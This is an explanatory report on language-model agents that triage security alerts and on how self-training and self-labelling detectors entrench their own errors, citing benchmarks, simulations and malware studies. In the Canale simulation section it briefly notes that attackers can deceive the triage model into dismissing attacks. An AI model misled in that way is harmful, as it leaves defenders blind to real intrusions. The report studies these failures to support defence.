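In one case, an account had logged in to its email seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The investigator proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins seemed too close together for a person. The challenger objected that every login had succeeded and none had come from outside, as also happens when a mail program reconnects. The judge correctly closed the alert.

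Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were attacks, and AIDA missed 7 of them (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. About 0.7% of the alerts it closed were attacks. Each alert cost about 11 cents to process, so processing the 13,800 alerts a day that reached staff at the Illinois supercomputing centre would cost about $1,500 a day.

The challenger and judge are probably not the reason AIDA missed so few attacks. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 cases were harmless alerts that the investigator had proposed to escalate. It never reversed the investigator's dismissal of an attack, and it never ordered a second round of searches.

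A smaller test on 300 of the alerts, in which the researchers removed one or two of the roles, points the same way. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that they report:

| Roles | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

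The investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the computing effort. With such small numbers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers found that the judge gave a statistically significant benefit, mainly by reducing false alarms, but they found no such benefit from the challenger.

The investigator's instructions are a more likely explanation for the low miss rate. They tell it that missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm, that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless, and that in a scan, the alert itself may contain the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues did not test AIDA without these instructions, so how much they affected the miss rate is uncertain. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network.

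### How far the ALERT-BENCH result extends

Two rules that detect web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A SOC that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody would know to do this in advance, but a classifier that tracks how analysts handle each category of alert, as AACT does, would probably learn it quickly.

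The main comparison therefore mostly tests how agents handle one kind of web scan. AIDA missed all three alerts from another type of scan and one of the two that recorded the attacker gaining higher privileges. These alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate, but they include the most serious step in the attack.

AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms on a second test network with more varied attacks. The researchers did not run the five simpler methods there. Both networks come from the same collection of staged attacks, and AIDA has not yet been tested on alerts from a working SOC.

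GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models, so a newer model may miss fewer than 40.4% of attacks. Size alone is a poor guide to a model's performance. With AIDA's instructions, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts.

### Other tests of language-model triage

Newer models have done much better when they were given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on alerts that each came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 recognised 96% of 50 attack alerts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all of them, although each recognised only four out of five in a second set. The agents had to analyse the recordings but did not have to find them, so the test left out the step at which the ALERT-BENCH agents often failed.

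GPT-4.1 also missed many attacks in a test without log searches. In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 178 alerts from a laboratory network, 104 of which were real threats. GPT-4.1 missed 29.8% of the threats and flagged 29.7% of the harmless alerts. The older GPT-4o missed only 5.8% of the threats but flagged over 70% of the harmless alerts.

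Rieger and colleagues also trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives a weight to each word or field in an alert. It scored higher than every language model on F1, a measure that falls when a system misses threats or raises false alarms. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled alerts from the same laboratory, while the language models were given no examples. Even so, a SOC with good labels may not need a language model for familiar kinds of alert.

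Some studies do not show how many attacks their systems miss. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between several agents. One identifies the type of alert, others run the searches suited to that type, and another combines the findings. CORTEX escalates an alert if any search result warrants it. On investigations from working SOCs, it achieved an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Its median time per alert was two and a half minutes, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent.

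Wei and colleagues also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but their definition is ambiguous. The rate could be the share of harmless alerts that CORTEX escalated, or the share of closed alerts that needed action, in which case one closure in seven was wrong. A SOC would need to know which before letting CORTEX close alerts.

In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to grade an alert's risk from its own fields. They report 94.2% accuracy, but this figure does not show how many attacks the models missed.

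### A simulation with a current model

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's current model, Gemini 4, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in a simulated company. The simulation had 200 staff, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack, and was modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. Detectors looked for suspicious events, and other software combined related signals into alerts. This first stage detected 39 of the 73 attacks in a two-day run.

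The language model then read each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some facts about the people and machines involved. If it answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert. Canale counted a detected attack as lost only if no alert about it remained:

| Triage | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
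| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives but also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks. Giving Gemini 4 search tools helped it keep a few more attacks but nearly tripled the false positives that remained. The models saw real traces of the missed attacks and judged them harmless. Invented evidence did not cause these errors, as no answer cited an event that was missing from the alert's evidence. Attackers can also deliberately deceive the model, which made it dismiss more attacks in the simulation.

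These losses suggest that the ALERT-BENCH result was not due only to an older model or a narrow set of alerts. However, ALERT-BENCH counts individual alerts, while Canale counts whole attacks, and an attack is lost only if none of its alerts reaches an analyst.

The simulation also differs from a real SOC. It had complete logs and about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than any real company would see. Canale therefore regards the system's good results as best cases.

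### Limiting in advance what the model may close

Canale then built a system in which fixed rules limit the model's authority. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, which the earlier software calculates without the language model. The model receives only the remaining alerts, and it can close one only if it returns "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

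Across three two-day runs, the first stage detected 127 attacks. The rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict, so the other 25 depended on the model. It missed none of those and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that reached an analyst.

Gemini 4 did not repeat its perfect score in three further runs, generated after Canale had fixed the design. It lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it, and two of those four belonged to types that Canale had not used when tuning the detection rules. Over all six runs, the model lost 4 of 48 such attacks, or 8%.

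The limits on what the model could close were only partly responsible for the improvement. Canale had also improved the software that combines signals, so that one attack tended to produce several alerts about linked people and machines. In one run, this change alone raised the share of all attacks that survived Gemini 4's triage from 37% to 67%. Removing the limits, with everything else unchanged, would have lost four more attacks in the first three runs. The limits added 2.5 false positives a day.

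### Whether the model's confidence means anything

A rule that lets a model close alerts at 0.9 confidence helps only if the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Canale also trained small models to do the triage. Every training example contained a confidence of 0.9, so the models gave that number for every answer and the rule blocked nothing.

In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the security company CrowdStrike to reason in writing about alerts from Windows computers before giving a verdict. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so the probability of the verdict word can be used to measure the model's confidence. But once the model had written out its reasoning, that probability was nearly always close to 1, whether or not the verdict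 was right.

Khanna and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a calibrator, to read the reasoning and estimate the chance that the verdict was correct. When they used an untrained model instead, the system found no alerts that met its standard for high confidence.

CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports that the trained model was right on 82.6% of alerts, compared with 55% to 71% for general-purpose models, including much larger ones. With the threshold set so that 98% of closures agreed with the human labels, the trained model could close 64.8% of the false positives, while a version that gave its verdict without reasoning could close 21.8%.

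Even with a 98% success rate, people had labelled 2 in every 100 closed alerts as real threats. That is 40 times the 0.05% break-even point if a review costs $25 and a missed threat costs $50,000. In live use, the rate would depend on how common threats are.

### When training made a model close more unfamiliar attacks

Canale also tried to improve a small triage model, Qwen3 4B, with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give highly rewarded answers more often. The model had first learned from labelled alerts through supervised training. When the training data included every type of attack in the test, reinforcement learning seemed to help, cutting the share of attack alerts that the model wrongly closed from 26.9% to 15.6%.

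Canale then repeated the experiment with ten attack types left out of the training data:

| Training | Unseen attack types wrongly closed | Familiar attack types wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 36% | 11% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% |
| Two supervised passes | 13% | 2% |

All six reinforcement-learning runs made the model close more attacks of both kinds, while a second supervised pass over the same data made it close fewer.

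The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to an analyst earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. If p is the probability that an alert comes from an attack, the average rewards are:

closing: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing an alert earned more whenever 1 − 2p was greater than 0.5p, which is true when p, the probability of an attack, is below 0.4. The reward therefore favoured closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. The model is likely to underestimate p for an unfamiliar kind of attack, which makes it more likely to close the alert.

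Canale could not confirm this explanation, because the trained models' confidence was fixed at 0.9 and so did not reflect their estimated probability of an attack. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five would lower the break-even point to about 15%, but the results were mixed. The model closed 43% and 70% of the unseen attack alerts in two runs, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty.

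Part of the reason is that this form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same alert and rescales their rewards. If the answers to an attack alert include only closures and referrals to an analyst, the gap between their rescaled rewards is the same however large the penalty for closing the alert is. The experiment was also small, with one 4-billion-parameter model and 83 alerts from unseen attack types. In each run, at most 39 of the 320 groups contained answers whose rewards differed enough to teach the model anything.

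## How a model that learns from its own labels entrenches its errors

Canale could penalise a model for closing an alert caused by an attack because the simulation recorded which events came from attacks. A working SOC has no such record. If a model closes an alert there and that alert enters the training data labelled "benign", the next version of the model learns to repeat the decision, whether or not it was right.

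### What self-training is

Self-training begins with a model that has learned from some labelled examples. The model labels new examples, and a new version of it trains on those labels, which researchers call pseudo-labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, define one round as a search for the model θ′ that minimises:

(1/n) × Σ loss(θ′(x), label that θ gives to x)

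Here θ is the old model, θ′ is a candidate for the new one, and the sum runs over n unlabelled examples x. The loss penalises the candidate for disagreeing with the old model's label. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a candidate is penalised for correcting one of the old model's mistakes but not for repeating it.

Most systems keep only the pseudo-labels that the model is confident about. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, a study of malware detectors that update themselves, give the usual rule, in which τ is a fixed threshold:

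pseudo-label = the more probable class, if its probability is at least τ; otherwise none

With the threshold τ at 0.9, a file that the model scores as 96% likely to be benign enters the training data as benign, and one at 70% stays out. This removes doubtful labels but still admits wrong labels that the model assigned with high confidence. The method is attractive because it needs no new human labels, which are expensive and often arrive late.

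A closing threshold can have the same effect in a SOC. If a SOC used one of Canale's closing thresholds, 0.7 or 0.9, and saved the closures as training labels, it would be self-training its model with τ set to that threshold. All the pseudo-labels would be benign, because alerts that the model does not close go to an analyst. Every wrong pseudo-label would therefore be an attack labelled benign, with no errors in the other direction to offset it.

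Several other ways of training a classifier look similar, but differ in who supplies the labels and for which examples:

| Method | Who supplies the label | Which examples get one |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from analysts | An analyst | Those that analysts handle |
| Active learning | An analyst | Usually those the model is least sure about |
| Training on another model's labels | A different model | Any |
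| Self-training | The model or an earlier version of it | Usually those the model is most sure about |

Active learning saves analysts' time by sending them only the most informative cases to label. However, if a model assigns a 99% probability to an attack being harmless, active learning will rarely send that attack to an analyst, and self-training will use it as an example of harmless activity.

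Labels from a different model carry that model's mistakes, which may at least differ from those of the model being trained. That difference can disappear if each system uses the other's output. For example, if a SOC trains a small classifier on a language model's alert closures and then shows the language model the classifier's scores, those scores would reflect the language model's own earlier verdicts. Learning from analysts can also come close to self-training if they approve nearly everything the model proposes.

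### Four routes by which a verdict returns

A model entrenches its errors most directly through retraining. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design developed at the bank Wells Fargo for spotting attacks in login records. Alerts that experts dismiss as benign become a training class called "expected". When the classifier later puts an alert in that class, the system records it and takes no action. Ghantasala and colleagues warn that such a loop can reinforce its own mistakes if the dismissed alerts are mislabelled. Experts make the original dismissals, so the model learns from its own labels only if the security operations centre (SOC) adds the classifier's later verdicts to the class.

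A model's verdicts can also affect its later ones through its input features, without any retraining. AACT's features include the share of recent similar alerts that analysts investigated. If a system like AACT counted its own closures as decisions not to investigate, each closure would lower that share for the next similar alert. The classifier's scores would then drift towards closing alerts, even though its weights stayed the same.

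Baselines of normal behaviour carry the same risk. Ghantasala and colleagues' design compares each login with the user's activity over the past 14 days, so an attacker's activity during that time could become part of what counts as normal. The design therefore keeps flagged events out of the baseline until someone resolves them, but an attack that the system never flagged can still enter it.

A language-model agent's past verdicts may re-enter its prompt, for example when it looks up similar closed tickets or its own notes about them. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that logins from a certain address come from a backup service, and closes several alerts for that reason. The closed tickets now mention the backup service, so if someone deletes the note, the agent can write it again from the tickets.

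Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They tested agents on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. In four comparisons, agents that wrote lessons from past records for the current task and then discarded them had success rates 3 to 28 percentage points higher than agents that stored the lessons.

Stored lessons could also do harm in other ways, such as by giving an agent advice that does not suit the new task. Wang and colleagues found a statistical association between flawed lessons and later ones, which is consistent with errors being reproduced but does not prove that they are. They also note that errors do not necessarily grow with each round, and that discarding the lessons does not remove the records of past mistakes.

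Wrong records can do damage even without a feedback loop. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that after researchers added errors to a driving agent's memory, the agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new during the test.

Suppression rules, which stop a detector from raising a certain kind of alert, are a fourth route by which errors become entrenched. A SOC may add one after a model has closed that kind of alert hundreds of times. Once the rule takes effect, there are no new tickets to check, whereas the other routes leave a wrong label on a ticket, which someone may later find and correct.

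### One category of alert over several months

Suppose a category of alert fires 1,000 times a month and 1% of the alerts are malicious. In the first month, analysts review all 1,000 and find 10 attacks. The SOC lets software close every alert in a category whose estimated malicious rate is below 2%, so nobody reviews this category from the second month on. The true rate then rises to 10%.

The table shows the running estimate at the end of each month under three ways of keeping the records:

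| Month | Attacks | Closures counted as benign | Closures excluded | Analysts label every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 / 2,000 = 0.5% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 110 / 2,000 = 5.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 / 3,000 = 0.33% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% | 210 / 3,000 = 7% |

If closed alerts count as benign labels, the estimate falls even while the software closes alerts for 100 attacks a month. The category then looks safer than it did before the attacks increased, which may benefit an attacker.

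Excluding the closures, as Sophos did when it trained AACT, keeps the estimate at 1%. The error stops growing, but the estimate is still wrong and the SOC still closes every alert. Correcting the estimate requires independent labels for some of the closed alerts, for example from a random audit.

Excluding automatic closures does make a later correction much easier. Suppose the software closes alerts for four months, then analysts review every alert in the category for a month and find 100 attacks. With closures excluded, the estimate rises to 110 / 2,000, or 5.5%, and automatic closing stops. With closures counted as benign, the estimate is only 110 / 6,000, or 1.8%, so the SOC would go back to closing the alerts despite having found 100 attacks among them.

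Using only the past 30 days of data would not solve the problem, because the 10 attacks that analysts found would have dropped out of the window by the end of the second month. If the SOC counted closures as benign, the estimate would then be 0 / 1,000. If it excluded them, the estimate would be 0 / 0, which AACT's rule sets to zero. AACT has some protection against this because it sends a sample of alerts to analysts.

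### Testing the argument for entrenchment

The general argument has four premises:

1. Some of the model's errors are confident enough to pass the threshold.
2. Those errors enter the training data as if they were true.
3. The next model fits them.
4. No independent evidence contradicts them.

If all four conditions hold, the next model will tend to make the same errors, often with more confidence, and will pass them on to the model after it. All four hold in the example above because of the numbers it uses, but in a real system one or more may not.

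There is good evidence that models make confident errors, and that self-training can increase that confidence. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on a few true labels and many pseudo-labels. They found that the classifiers' confidence in their wrong predictions rose sharply during training. They call the underlying problem confirmation bias, in which a network overfits its own incorrect pseudo-labels, becomes more confident in them and resists change.

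Change over time makes a model's confidence less reliable. On two collections of Android apps, Alam and colleagues found that their models were less confident when they labelled an app as malware than when they labelled one as benign. They attribute this to malware changing faster than benign apps. A single confidence threshold would then reject more of the malware labels and skew the training data towards benign apps, so Alam and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class.

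A new kind of attack can also resemble something familiar. Ghantasala and colleagues therefore accept a classification only if the model is confident and the login is close enough to past examples of that class. They say this reduces the risk of confidently mislabelling a new attack but does not remove it.

Of the conditions that entrench errors, a SOC has most control over whether the model's labels are recorded as true. If each ticket shows whether a person or a model closed it, the SOC can leave the model's closures out of the training data. It also needs to keep them out of features and prompts, because training a classifier only on analysts' labels does not help much if an agent working beside it treats old automatic closures as settled cases.

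A new model can learn labelling errors that follow a pattern as easily as it learns correct labels. If the errors are scattered at random, nothing in the alerts predicts them, so a fairly simple model will mostly average them out.

Many of the misses in ALERT-BENCH came after searches that found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues report that all five methods missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, and 20 of these came from scans of WordPress, a program for running websites. If the methods had missed alerts independently, they would have shared only about 9 misses. The methods used the same language model and search tools, which probably explains part of the overlap. A classifier that learned from their verdicts would be trained on many WordPress scans labelled harmless.

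Arazo and colleagues show how much the result depends on the number of true labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the classifier either 500 or 4,000 true labels. It processed images in batches of 100, so with 500 true labels an average batch contained only about one image with a true label. They tried two remedies, putting at least 16 images with true labels in each batch and using mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence.

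| Training method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

For comparison, networks that learned from the true labels alone had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have helped when there were many true labels and done harm when there were few, although those tests used a slightly different set-up. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse as the number of true labels falls.

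These remedies may work less well in a SOC. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, and Arazo and colleagues used this in training to discourage the network from putting everything in one class. In a SOC, attacks are rare and their share of alerts can change. The true labels in the experiment also covered all ten classes, whereas a SOC may have no true labels for the kind of attack whose alerts its model keeps closing.

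The amount of training between rounds of pseudo-labelling also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared different amounts in an experiment with speech recordings. Ten passes through the data per round gave the most consistently accurate labels. With 50 passes per round, the F1 score of the pseudo-labels in one test fell from about 0.45 to 0.24, probably because the longer training gave the model more opportunity to fit its own mistakes.

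A SOC gets some evidence that its model did not produce. For example, another alert may expose the attack behind an earlier one, or a customer may report a breach. How much of this evidence is enough depends partly on how the SOC collects it.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a system that adds m human labels and k model labels to its training data in each round. Bias here means the gap between some statistic of the human labels and the same statistic of the model's predictions, such as the share of alerts called malicious. Suppose that one round of training can add at most δ to the bias already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the total bias then never exceeds:

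((m + k) / m) × δ

With 500 human labels and 500 model labels per round, the limit is 2δ. With 50 human labels and 950 model labels, it is 20δ. As the number of human labels approaches zero, the limit grows without bound and the guarantee disappears.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample of the cases that the model labels. In a SOC, analysts usually see only the alerts that the model did not close. AACT passed 39% of its alerts to analysts, which would give a limit of about 2.6δ if those alerts had been selected at random, but they were not. If the model always closes a category of alerts, human labels in other categories do not limit its error in that one, however many there are. In the worked example, m is zero for that category from the second month onwards.

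Taori and Hashimoto also found that bias depends on how a model turns probabilities into labels. In their example, two-thirds of the female health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the more likely label will label them all nurses, so the next training set will contain too many nurses. The proportion stays correct if the model instead labels a random two-thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors.

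Most rules for closing alerts pick the more likely label. If 1% of the alerts in a category are malicious and the model cannot tell which ones, it will label the whole category benign. Marking a random 1% as malicious would keep the overall rate right in the records, but most of the marked alerts would be the wrong ones. The recorded rate would also stay at 1% if the true rate rose to 10%.

Standard performance figures may not reveal the problem. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments, retraining on a mixture of human and model labels made the classifier more accurate overall but also more biased.

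### When self-training helps

Self-training can work well when the data change gradually. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the sex of pupils in American school portraits, using 2,000 labelled photographs taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%. When the classifier instead worked through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between, retraining itself at each step, it reached 84%.

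The gradual method works because the photographs change only slightly at each step. The old classifier therefore labels most of them correctly, and the new one can adjust. After several steps, the classifier can correctly label photographs that the original would have got wrong.

Kumar and colleagues' main guarantee holds only if each step is small compared with the distance between typical examples and the boundary that separates the classes, and the share of examples in each class stays the same. Training must also include regularisation, which limits how closely or how confidently a model can fit its data. The old model already fits its own labels perfectly, so without regularisation, training on them need not change it.

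They also recommend hard labels, such as "benign", over probabilities, such as "80% benign". A model that trains on its own probabilities already matches them, so again it may not change. Arazo and colleagues got better results with probabilities, but their images did not change over time, and their training included a separate term that pushed the model towards a clear choice.

The worked example breaks the condition about class shares, because the malicious share rises from 1% to 10%. New attack methods may break the condition about small steps. Kumar and colleagues showed the effect of breaking it with images of handwritten digits that ended up rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. When the rotation increased gradually, self-training reached 88% accuracy. When they instead mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits into the upright ones, it reached only 33.5%, about the same as going straight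 to the rotated digits. The mix changed gradually, but no image was rotated by an intermediate angle.

A malware family that its developers alter slightly each month is like the slowly rotating digits, while a new technique that makes up a growing share of alerts is more like the mixture. Alam and colleagues extend Kumar and colleagues' theory to malware, partly because the Android apps they measured moved steadily further from the training data. But they measured each month's apps as a whole, so a growing number of completely new apps could produce the same trend.

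Kumar and colleagues proved that, even when all the conditions hold, the loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the data do not change at all, one round of self-training can still double the loss, although over many rounds it grows no faster than linearly. Leaving the model alone would be better in that case. These are worst cases, and the portraits show that the typical result can be much better.

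Later theory helps explain why a few rounds may help while many do harm. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, studied a linear model with more features than training examples. In each round, a new model learns only from the previous model's predictions on fresh data. This gradually removes random errors that came from the first training set, but also some of the real pattern. The total error can therefore fall at first and rise later, so there is a best round at which to stop.

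How long a pattern survives depends on its strength. In the simplest version of the theory, the data vary s times as much along the direction of the real pattern as along any other. If there are twice as many features as examples, the share of the pattern that remains after the first fit and t rounds of self-training is:

(s / (s + 1))^(t + 1)

After nine rounds, a strong pattern with s = 25 keeps about 68% of its original strength, while a weak one with s = 2 keeps less than 2%. The signs of a rare attack appear in few alerts, so they may add little variation to the data and therefore form a weak pattern. If so, repeated self-training could erase what a classifier had learned about rare attacks while it still handled common alerts well. This is an inference from a simple model, and Wu and colleagues did not study security data. Their model also never reuses the original human labels, whereas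 a SOC can include them in every round.

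## Experiments with detectors that label their own training data

Most direct evidence about self-labelling comes from detectors of malware and network intrusions, because researchers can test these on dated collections whose true labels are known. In a typical experiment, they train a classifier on the oldest files, use it to label the next month's files, retrain it on those labels and repeat. They use the true labels for the later months only to count the classifier's mistakes.

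The results apply only partly to alert triage. The loop is the same, and in both fields attackers change their methods to avoid detection. But a malicious file is usually malicious wherever it runs, whereas the right label for an alert can depend on what a company sells or which tool a colleague has just installed. The share of malicious examples also differs. Malware makes up a tenth or less of most of the Android collections and about half of the largest Windows ones, while only 0.01% of alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre came from true attacks.

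These detectors also add both "malware" and "benign" pseudo-labels to their training data, while a SOC that saves only its automatic closures adds only benign ones. Network-intrusion detection is closer to triage, but *INSOMNIA* (Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) notes that its challenges differ from those of malware detection. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how self-training fails, and of which repairs help, than of how large the effect would be in a SOC.

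Most of them report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a detector flags 100 files and 80 of them are malware, its precision is 80%. If there are 200 malware files in total, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 53%.

### DroidEvolver and self-poisoning

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) presented *DroidEvolver*, an Android malware detector that updated itself without human involvement. They trained it on 6,286 apps from 2011, then had it classify 57,539 apps from the next five years. Its F1 started at 95.27% and fell by an average of only 1.06% a year, although it received no more true labels. In the fifth year, its F1 was ten times that of MaMaDroid, a leading detector of the time.

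*MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how DroidEvolver works. DroidEvolver combines the scores of five linear classifiers into one verdict on each new app. If one classifier has drifted away from the others, DroidEvolver leaves it out of the verdict and then retrains it on that verdict. This can repair a single classifier that has gone out of date. But if most of the five make the same mistake, retraining makes a correct classifier learn it too.

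Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-examined DroidEvolver in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. About half of the apps in the original data were malware, a far higher share than users encounter in practice. According to Alam and colleagues, DroidEvolver's performance dropped suddenly and severely after Kan and colleagues corrected this and other biases. The cause was self-poisoning, in which wrong pseudo-labels produced more wrong ones.

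Axelsson's arithmetic suggests one reason why the share of malware matters so much. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless files, and that it labels 2,000 files:

| Malware files in the 2,000 | "Malware" labels that are wrong | "Benign" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 of 950 (5%) | 100 of 1,050 (10%) |
| 200 | 90 of 270 (33%) | 20 of 1,730 (1.2%) |
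| 20 | 99 of 117 (85%) | 2 of 1,883 (0.1%) |

The detector performs equally well in every row, but when malware is rare, most of the files it labels as malware and would train on are harmless. The false omission rate in the last column falls as malware becomes rarer, so the benign labels seem to improve, but they still include a tenth of all the malware. A SOC that trained on its automatic closures would be adding labels like those in the bottom right of the table, which are almost all correct but include every attack the model missed.

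Kan and colleagues also proposed an improved version, DroidEvolver++. According to Alam and colleagues, it too deteriorated quickly when it learned only from pseudo-labels. In the clearest test, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues ran the same DroidEvolver++ classifiers with and without updates from their own labels. The updates lowered F1 by 2.65%.

Self-poisoning can make a detector flag harmless files or miss malicious ones. In the ADAPT study, Alam and colleagues tested several self-training methods on five collections of files. One method, Adaptive Random Forest, eventually flagged 91.8% of the harmless files in EMBER, a collection of Windows files. It also missed 80% of the malicious files in a PDF collection. Both Adaptive Random Forest and DroidEvolver++ learn from new files without going back to the original training data, so they have no fixed set of true labels to correct their errors.

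### Updates that keep the original labels

INSOMNIA, developed by Andresini and colleagues, applies self-labelling to network traffic. It is designed to update its model continuously, using active learning to speed up the updates and estimated labels to reduce the work of labelling. They also extended a method for testing malware detectors in time order to network intrusions. They concluded that intrusion detectors need testing under changing conditions to be effective.

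Alam and colleagues later adapted INSOMNIA to malware and ran it without new human labels. It outperformed the best model that was never updated on two Android collections, with F1 scores of 49.8% compared with 44.9% on the first and 68.1% compared with 66.5% on the second, but did worse on the other three collections. On the second Android collection, its performance was fairly stable for two years and then fell sharply, so a two-year evaluation would have missed the decline.

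MORPH uses a neural network and updates it once a month. It selects pseudo-labels differently for malware and benign apps. Malware authors try to make their work look harmless, so new malware often gets an uncertain score, while benign apps seldom look malicious. MORPH therefore accepts a random selection of the apps it scores as at least 60% likely to be malware, and an equal number of benign apps, choosing those it is most confident about. Half of each training batch comes from the original labelled data.

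Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues trained MORPH on Android apps from 2019 and tested it on apps from 2020 and 2021. They also trained it on one month of Windows files from EMBER and tested it on 22 months of files. Compared with the same network without updates, MORPH raised average F1 by 4.07% on the Android apps and 0.83% on the Windows files. It reduced the false negative rate, the share of malware labelled benign, by 14.78% on Android and 5.74% on Windows. Much of the benefit on Windows came after January 2018, when the files became harder to classify and MORPH recovered better than the fixed network. Mild self-poisoning appeared towards the end of the Android test.

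MORPH's average F1 was 53.8%, compared with 23.3% for DroidEvolver++. Self-training explains only a small part of that gap, since it raised MORPH's score by about 4%. Most of the difference probably comes from MORPH using a neural network instead of linear classifiers.

The gain was much larger when the researchers limited the original training set to five malware families. Self-updates then raised F1 on the Windows files by 36.6%, though they also caused more false alarms in later months. But MORPH can learn a new family only if it already labels some of that family's members correctly. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues therefore expect that a family that behaves very differently from anything in the training set will still need human labels. This fits the theory of self-training, in which a model can follow gradual change much more easily than a sudden jump.

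### ADAPT's two moving thresholds

ADAPT builds on the same difference between the classes, but its thresholds change each month. It starts with a base threshold for each class and mixes in the model's average confidence:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

The average covers all the files that the model assigned to the class that month. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the threshold moves. Suppose the base threshold for malware is 0.70 and λ is 0.5. If the model's malware verdicts have an average confidence of 0.90, the threshold is 0.80. If malware changes and the average falls to 0.70, the threshold also falls to 0.70, which lets more of the changed malware into the training data. But ADAPT then accepts less certain labels just when the model's confidence has fallen.

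The researchers chose the base thresholds by testing many settings. On APIGraph, an Android dataset, the best were 0.96 to 0.98 for benign labels and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware labels. A wrong benign label trains the model to miss malware, so ADAPT requires much more confidence for benign labels. The lower malware threshold means that it labels harmless apps as malware more often.

To make the model's confidence more reliable, ADAPT also uses mixup, the blending that Arazo and colleagues tried on images. It gives each pair of training examples a random weight w:

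blended example = w × example A + (1 − w) × example B

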